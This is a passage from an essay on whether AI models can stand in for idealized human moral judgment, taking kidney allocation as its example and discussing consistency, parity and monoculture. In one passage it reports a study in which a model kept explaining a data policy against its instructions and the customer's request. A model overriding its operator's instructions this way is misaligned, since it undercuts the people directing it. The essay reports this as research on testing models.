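But many hard choices don't behave like ties. If two patients are exactly tied, any improvement for one should make that patient the better choice. Suppose patient A would now gain one more month of life, which adds about 0.02 points on the committee member's weights. An error-free judge who used the same weights would choose A every time. Yet a thoughtful person who found the original choice hard might find the new one just as hard. Philosophers call this the *small-improvement argument*, and it suggests that the patients were never exactly tied.

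If neither of two options is better and they aren't equal either, they may be *incomparable*. Ruth Chang argues for another possibility, that they are *on a par*, which means they are comparable but neither better, worse nor equal. For example, a patient who would live longer and a patient who has waited longer might have claims to treatment that are on a par. If so, a fully informed judge could reasonably choose either patient, and might still be able to if one patient's claim became slightly stronger.

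Skeptics reply that people find the choice hard because they don't know enough. One patient may have the stronger claim, or the two may be exactly equal, but nobody can weigh years of life against years of waiting precisely enough to tell. On that view, full information and perfect reasoning would remove the variation. Others say that "stronger claim" is vague and has no exact boundary, just as no exact number of hairs makes someone bald. The small-improvement argument doesn't rule out these explanations, because a person who is unsure which patient has the stronger claim would still be unsure if one patient's claim improved slightly. The Bradley-Terry model can't settle the dispute either, since it gives every option a single number and so can't represent parity.

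Even if either choice is permissible, a committee may have good reason not to alternate. Patients could fairly complain if, for no reason, it favored life expectancy in January and waiting time in February. It could use a lottery each time or adopt one policy and keep to it. Chang holds that when two options are on a par, committing to one can give people a new reason to choose it. Such a commitment would make the committee's later choices consistent, even though reflection had not shown that one patient's claim was stronger.

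### When reflection can end in different places

Reflection could also lead to several different final views, each of them stable. Rawls asks whether there is only one reflective equilibrium, and whether a person's starting judgments or course of reflection could affect where they end up. He calls such questions "far beyond our reach", and adopts the working assumption that people's principles in equilibrium would be roughly the same, or would divide along a few familiar lines.

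In the 1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised related objections to theories of well-being that appeal to what a person would want with full information. How people respond to an experience depends partly on what they have already experienced, so someone who learned about the same possible lives in a different order might want a different life. Their objections were about well-being, but the same difficulty can arise for moral judgments.

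In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) develops the problem for the view that what people should value depends on what their idealized selves would value. He imagines an altruist who learns that reading a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or logical errors, would turn them into an egoist. The altruist may regard this change as brainwashing before reading the novel but would call it an insight afterward. Full information seems to require reading the novel, and the facts alone don't show which description is right.

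People can't easily choose the correct method of reflection without assuming part of the answer. They could use the method they currently prefer, but they may be torn between methods or prefer a bad one. They could instead ask which method their idealized selves would endorse, but Carlsmith points out that this is circular. For example, someone who had been brainwashed might endorse the brainwashing.

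More reflection may not remove order effects. A person could try considering the arguments in every possible order, but ten arguments have more than 3.6 million orders. If those orders led to different conclusions, the person would still need a rule for combining the conclusions, and different rules could give different results. Carlsmith describes a similar regress, in which any process of checking seems to need another to check it.

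Accounts of idealization differ in how much this divergence matters. Smith's requires fully rational people to converge, because he thinks that otherwise no reasons would apply to everyone. A philosopher who believes that moral truths don't depend on anyone's reflection could accept that routes diverge and conclude that some lead to mistakes. Yudkowsky is willing to accept several self-consistent endpoints. Where humanity's future wishes are unpredictable, he wants the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* likewise limits the AI to acting on wishes that most extrapolated people would predictably share.

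Carlsmith thinks partial agreement among a person's possible idealized selves may still be useful. He doubts that many of his own would devote their lives to eating bricks, so he can treat living that way as a mistake even if those selves disagree about much else. Where idealized selves disagree, he argues that people have to choose which ideal to follow, because there may be no answer to discover.

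In the kidney example, nearly every course of reflection would probably lead the committee member to choose patient A in the lopsided pair. On Contested 2, she might settle on 0.1 points per year if she first heard that counting years of life is unfair to older patients, but on 0.2 if she first heard that every year of life matters equally, whoever lives it. She would then give the kidney to patient A in one case and to patient B in the other. Either way, she would be perfectly consistent on a retest, because she can go through only one of the two courses of reflection.

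## Is varying no more than people do good enough for a stand-in?

A model that varies no more than people do could still be a poor stand-in. The human-level standard limits how many answers change, but it doesn't cover which ones change or whether any of them are right. But there is a serious argument for the standard, and the obvious alternative, a stricter limit, has problems too.

### The case for accepting the human level

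People are the only working example of moral reflection. Society trusts juries and hospital committees with serious decisions even though their members might answer differently next week. A rule disqualifying anyone who gave two different answers to the same question would have excluded 47 of the 52 participants in the second kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues.

This argument works best when the model replaces a modest process. If a hospital committee would otherwise settle a question in one afternoon, a model that varies as much as the members do saves them that time without being less consistent.

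Legal scholars have proposed a similar standard for AI in general. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) discusses duties such as "reasonable care", which judges apply to people by imagining themselves in the same position. Judges can't do that with an AI system, so the article suggests requiring the system to perform at least as well as a human would. Members of the relevant profession could then give evidence about what a competent person would have done, and the public already accepts that level of risk. Under this proposal, regulators might raise the standard as AI improves. The proposal also allows for a lower standard where experts are scarce, since people might accept a slightly less accurate diagnosis if it came much sooner.

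Colin Allen and colleagues proposed a comparative Moral Turing Test in 2000, which a machine passes if people don't judge it less moral than a human. Aharoni (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, without telling them which were which. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations as better on almost every dimension, including trustworthiness. But such ratings measure how good an evaluation looks, not whether the model would give it again. Allen and colleagues also doubted that matching people was enough, because people often do things that nobody would accept from a machine.

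The main reply is that a stand-in has a different job. People's retest scores come from quick survey answers, which took an average of 9 to 14 seconds on one contested kidney pair. A model that replaces a month of careful thought should be compared with people who have thought for a month, and they may be far more consistent. Rejecting a model doesn't disqualify human committee members either, because their authority doesn't depend on their retest scores. They can question one another, explain a decision to a patient's family and take responsibility for it, whereas a stand-in is useful only if its verdicts are a good guide to what the members would conclude.

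The human standard also doesn't have to be the average person. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". An average retest score is more like the safety record of all drivers. Limiting the comparison to the most consistent participants wouldn't fix this, because some of them were consistent only by looking at a single fact about each patient.

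### "Human level" depends on how many answers count

The same people can have very different consistency scores depending on how many of their answers researchers combine. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the retest correlation for the average of *k* answers from *r*, the correlation for single answers:

correlation for the average of *k* answers = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

On the sacrificial dilemmas, *r* averaged .66, so noise accounts for about 34% of the variance. Averaging five answers leaves the other 66% unchanged. If the errors are independent, it also divides the variance of the noise by five, to 6.8%:

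.66 / (.66 + .068) = .91

People therefore fall just short of the conventional .70 with single answers and easily exceed it with averages of five. The improvement is smaller if the errors aren't independent, for example if five answers given on one afternoon all reflect the same bad mood. If half of the noise affected all five answers equally, the correlation would rise only to .76.

The effect on two-way choices can be even larger. Someone with a self-disagreement rate of 14% on a question gives their usual answer about 92% of the time. If they answered five times and took the majority, a second set of five would produce a different majority less than 1% of the time. A model that "varies no more than people" could therefore have a self-disagreement rate of 14% or of 1%, depending on whether it is compared with a person's single answers or with their majority answers.

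The stricter figure seems more appropriate for a stand-in. A person who reflects for a month comes back to the question on many days, which is more like giving many answers than giving one. But reflection can also change the person's view, which averaging doesn't capture.

### The case for a stricter bar

One argument for requiring a stand-in to be more consistent than people is that idealizing human judgment should remove noise. A model that misread patients' files as often as tired committee members do would repeat the mistakes that reflection is meant to correct.

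Another argument is that the stakes can be high, a point Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also make about people's judgments. If a model that disagrees with itself 14% of the time allocated 10,000 organs, running it again would send about 1,400 of them to different patients.

*Incoherent by Design?* supports a strict position, arguing that developers can't reliably align a system with human values if the system contradicts itself. The three models it tested, all fairly small, had contradiction rates as high as 78% on some scenarios. AI agents and human annotators translated the models' free-text answers into logical statements for comparison, so some of the contradictions could be translation errors.

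Defenders of the human level can reply to the first argument that some variation might survive idealized reflection, because some close cases may have no single right answer. The argument about stakes also needs a qualification, because although every decision about a kidney is grave, it may matter much less which of two particular patients gets it. Under the weights of the imaginary committee member in the previous section, giving the kidney to the lower-scoring patient loses 5.6 points in the lopsided pair and 0.4 points in Contested 2, so reversing the first decision would be 14 times as bad as reversing the second. Both reversals would count the same toward a limit on the total number, however strict.

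### Shared errors and independent errors

A single model can also repeat its errors wherever people use it, while the errors of separate people partly cancel out. Researchers call the use of one model by many decision-makers *algorithmic monoculture*. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisy, independent evaluators would, because the shared rule fails everyone at once. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes errors as perfectly correlated across institutions that use the same model.

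Suppose 100 hospitals face the same choice between two kinds of patient, one of which has the stronger claim. If each committee decides independently and has a 14% chance of choosing wrongly, the number of mistakes will average 14 and usually fall between 7 and 21. If all 100 instead use the same model, which never varies and has a 14% chance of being wrong about this choice, the expected number of mistakes is still 14, but the actual number will be either 0 or 100.

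The difference matters to a patient who can apply to several hospitals. Three independent committees would all wrongly reject the same patient about 0.3% of the time (0.14 × 0.14 × 0.14), compared with 14% for three hospitals using the same unvarying model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews research on this kind of *systemic exclusion* and research suggesting that monoculture in hiring can also hurt employers.

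This is a good argument against relying on one model, but a poor argument for requiring that model to be more consistent. If each hospital ran the model separately, a model that gave the wrong verdict in 14% of its runs would spread its mistakes across hospitals much as independent committees do. Setting its temperature to zero would give every hospital the model's most probable verdict, so they would all be right or all make the same mistake. To reduce shared errors, hospitals would need a more accurate model or several different ones.

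Models seem to vary their answers less than people do. *Who Gets the Kidney?* ran eight models 60 times each on 14 pairs of patients, at a temperature of 1. Between 0.2% and 6.2% of the models' answers went against their most common choice, compared with 17.3% of people's answers. The human figure includes disagreement between people, so it doesn't measure how often one person changes their answer. But a hospital system that replaced many people with one model would lose that disagreement, and might adopt the model's peculiarities. When two patients differed only in how many dependents they had, Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to favor the one with fewer, contrary to most people. A model with that preference could affect patients across the whole system, whereas a committee with the same preference would affect only one hospital's patients.

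People's errors don't cancel completely either. When wording biases most people in the same direction, as it did with the philosophers who judged the nuclear meltdown, a majority vote preserves the bias. Assuming that people's errors are independent therefore favors people in the comparison with AI models.

Using several models might not restore much independence. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared human and model judgments on 500 moral questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with one another 91% of the time, slightly more than the 88% agreement among the human annotators. That could mean that the models share flaws, but *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models can also agree because a question is easy, and that a question they all get wrong may just be hard. Whether models agree "too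 much" depends on the baseline researchers use.

If hospitals could find several equally accurate models that made different mistakes, they could limit the damage from any one of them. Research cited in *Monoculture Robust Learning* suggests that such models exist for many prediction tasks. But two hospitals could then treat the same patient differently merely because they had bought different software.

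### Consistent but wrong

A third position is that both sides are arguing about the wrong measure, because a model that chooses the wrong patient every time would pass any consistency test.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) gives an example from outside ethics of models that repeated their own judgments but agreed poorly with people's. Two small models graded 300 short texts on a scale from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same grade all three times on 97.3% of the texts, and Qwen2.5-7B did so on 92.3%. But their grades had correlations of only .28 and .34 with the average grades from nine people. Disagreement among the people doesn't explain this, since their grades had an average correlation of .97 with one another. On average, LLaMA graded the texts 23 points higher than people did.

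A good model can also fail the test. Suppose 40 of 100 cases are exact ties, and the model picks at random on those and always picks the better option on the rest. Its self-disagreement rate is 20%, well above the 14% that people showed on the dilemmas.

Tests without a human baseline can have the same problem. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, propose four conditions that a model's behavior should meet whatever moral views it expresses, including *decisiveness*. A model that takes an action with probability *p* scores 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 1 minus twice its self-disagreement rate, so an even split scores zero. Libert and colleagues object to even splits because nobody can predict the verdict or give a moral reason for it, but an even split may be reasonable when the options are tied.

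Their scoring does allow a solution, because a model that always hands the decision to a person counts as decisive. A stand-in could likewise answer "these claims are equal, so draw lots" every time. The models in *Who Gets the Kidney?* rarely chose the coin-flip option, whereas most of the newer models in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* left the choice of patient to chance nearly every time.

Defenders of a consistency standard can reply that it is only a minimum. Where one answer is right, a model with a self-disagreement rate of 14% must be wrong at least 7.6% of the time, so reversals reveal mistakes. They are also among the few mistakes researchers can count without an answer key. This is a fair defense of retesting, but it applies only to cases with a right answer, and an average over all cases mixes those cases with ties.

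### Three stand-ins compared

Three hypothetical stand-ins judge the same 100 cases. In 72 of them one option is clearly better, and in the other 28 the options are equally good. The *fixed* stand-in never changes an answer. The *noisy* one has a self-disagreement rate of 14% on every case. The *selective* one never varies on the 72 clear cases but picks each option half the time on the other 28, so its average rate is also 14% (28% of cases × 50%).

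| | Fixed | Noisy | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that differ between two runs | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Of these, on the 72 clear cases | 0 | about 10 | 0 |
| Of these, on the 28 close cases | 0 | about 4 | 14 |
| Clear cases that get an unusual answer in any one run | 0 | 5 or 6 | 0 |
| Answers that differ if each is the majority of five runs | 0 | about 1 | 14 |

All three stand-ins meet a standard of 14%. If the noisy stand-in's usual answers are right, it picks the clearly worse option in five or six cases in each run, while the selective one never does.

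Taking the majority answer from five runs removes nearly all of the noisy stand-in's variation. It removes none of the selective stand-in's, because that stand-in is evenly split on some cases, and the majority of five coin tosses is as unpredictable as a single toss. Researchers could use the same test on a real model. If the model disagrees with itself much less often when they compare majorities instead of single runs, most of its variation was scattered noise. If the disagreement hardly falls, the model is close to evenly split on a group of cases.

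The fixed stand-in has the best consistency score, but that score doesn't measure whether its answers are right. If it is wrong about 12 of the clear cases, it makes more than twice as many mistakes as the noisy stand-in and repeats them every time. It also gives firm verdicts on the close cases, so a committee would never learn that either choice was acceptable.

The selective stand-in looks best only because the 28 close cases in the example are assumed to be ties. If each has a better option that the model can't detect, the model will choose wrongly in 14 of them on average. A useful test therefore has to examine where a model varies and why.

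### Does the model vary only on close cases?

Researchers could set a strict limit on variation in clear cases and a loose one, or none, in close cases. People disagreed with themselves 1.7% of the time on the lopsided kidney pair. That rate would be a stricter human standard for clear cases than an average over easy and hard ones.

Deciding which cases are close is difficult. Researchers can't label a case close just because the model keeps changing its answer, or every model would pass. They could avoid this circularity by using other questions to estimate how much weight the model gives each factor, as Keswani and colleagues did with people.

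Wasson and colleagues used a cruder threshold. Their strictest test required a model to follow a single ranking of moral violations with at least 90% probability on every pair, and only 8 of 60 sets of choices passed. They suggest that one consistent ranking may suit high-stakes settings governed by a protocol, but a model serving people with different moral views might need to draw on several. Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted a mixture of rankings. The 90% threshold would be unfair to a stand-in with a sensible ranking in which two violations are almost equally bad.

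Even a well-designed version of this test measures closeness by the model's own values. A model that gave no weight to waiting time would treat some clear cases as close and some close cases as clear, and it could still pass. An overconfident model that treated every case as clear could also pass.

### Does it ignore irrelevant changes and respond to relevant ones?

Libert and colleagues tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will cause harm. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each situation at five levels of severity, and ran every combination 100 times at a temperature of 0.7.

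At a single level of severity, paraphrasing changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the action by as much as 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models had at least one gap of more than 50 points. A 99-point change means the model almost never acted under one wording and almost always acted under another, so it disagreed with itself at most 2% of the time when either wording was repeated. In a retest with identical text, it would have seemed far more consistent than people, even though a paraphrase could reverse nearly every verdict.

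A model could pass an invariance test by ignoring everything about the case, so Libert and colleagues also checked whether verdicts changed when they should. As the stakes rise along a single scale, such as the amount of harm, a model's rate of acting should move in only one direction or stay the same. In the second job, a technical-support agent could recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it 96% of the time when it was cheap and 2% of the time when it cost half the customer's monthly pension. GPT-5.4 recommended it less often as the price rose, but then more often at the highest price.

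The researchers also created versions in which everyone involved preferred the same option and the relevant authority permitted it. In the third job, a customer asked about a financial company's data policy, and the model's instructions favored linking to the policy instead of explaining it. Sonnet nearly always explained it anyway. In some runs it did so even after the legal team had reported errors in the internal documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online. Its answers were consistent, but they failed to take account of new information, and across the versions with an agreed answer it chose correctly only about 72% of the time.

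Libert and colleagues warn that holding a firm preference may be the easiest way to score well, so training models on these scores might make them follow rules rigidly. They recommend using the tests to check models, not to train them.

This kind of test would miss a bias that appears under every wording, and researchers have to make moral judgments about which changes are irrelevant. Models that behave in opposite ways can also score equally well. Kimi K2.6 followed the company's instruction to link to the policy 85% to 90% of the time, and its overall score on that job was 0.80, almost the same as Sonnet's 0.81. A committee would still have to decide which model was right.

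### Do changes last and follow from reasons?

Researchers can test whether a person's change of mind lasts by asking again a week later. This doesn't work for a model that keeps no record of earlier requests. Researchers could instead add an argument to the prompt and check whether the new verdict holds across repeated runs and different wordings. They could also check whether it carries over to the other cases the argument covers, and only to those.

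In Contested 2, for example, patient B would gain more years of life. The argument that counting years is unfair to older patients should make a stand-in less inclined to favor B. It should not affect a choice between two patients of the same age who would gain the same number of years. A flawed argument of similar length, or a user disagreeing without giving a reason, should have little effect.

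Reading a model's explanation would be simpler, but explanations may not reveal what produced the verdict. Machidon and colleagues found that the three leading models matched the majority of human annotators on 88% to 89% of questions but often cited different moral principles from the annotators. They measured overlap as the number of principles both parties cited divided by the number either cited. If one cites harm and justice and the other cites harm and respect, the overlap is one third. On everyday moral questions, the average overlap was 0.35 between people and models, 0.42 between one person and another, and 0.69 between the leading models. Models therefore differed from people in the principles they cited only a little more than people differed from one another.

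Machidon and colleagues treat these principles as stated reasons, not as evidence of how the models reached their verdicts. Changing a fact or an argument and checking whether the verdict changes gives better evidence of what a model responds to.

This test measures whether a model responds to arguments, but a persuasive bad argument can also produce a lasting and well-explained change. Researchers would have to agree in advance on which arguments should change the model's judgment. That is fairly easy for a correction of fact or logic, but much harder for a claim about fairness to older patients.

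### Do different starting points lead to the same verdict?

The last test is closest to what a stand-in is for. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, describes a wider version of Rawls's reflective equilibrium that also includes background theories, such as findings from psychology. One objection is that reflection could lead to several different sets of beliefs. Brophy reports the reply that people can compare these sets as scientists compare theories, by how much they explain and how simple they are, and that some variety may even be a virtue.

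*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) mentions several simulation studies prompted by the question of when different people's reflections would converge. With a stand-in, researchers could test this directly by giving separate runs different initial judgments, or the same arguments in a different order, and letting each run work through all the material before giving a final verdict.

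The results need a baseline, because even runs with the same starting point will sometimes disagree. Suppose that runs starting with the argument about older patients choose patient A 90% of the time, and runs starting with the argument that every year of life matters equally choose A 30% of the time. The self-disagreement rates are 18% and 42%, an average of 30%. Two runs from different starting points disagree more than twice as often:

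0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%

The gap between 30% and 66% shows how much the starting point matters. An ordinary retest would not reveal this effect because every run starts from the same place.

Agreement among the runs would be encouraging but not conclusive, because they all come from a model with the same training, and even a hundred of them could share a bias that no order of arguments would remove. Models from other companies would help only to the extent that their training differs. Disagreement wouldn't necessarily count against the model, because people's idealized reflection might also lead to more than one conclusion. In that case, a committee would learn more from seeing each verdict with the assumptions behind it than from an average.
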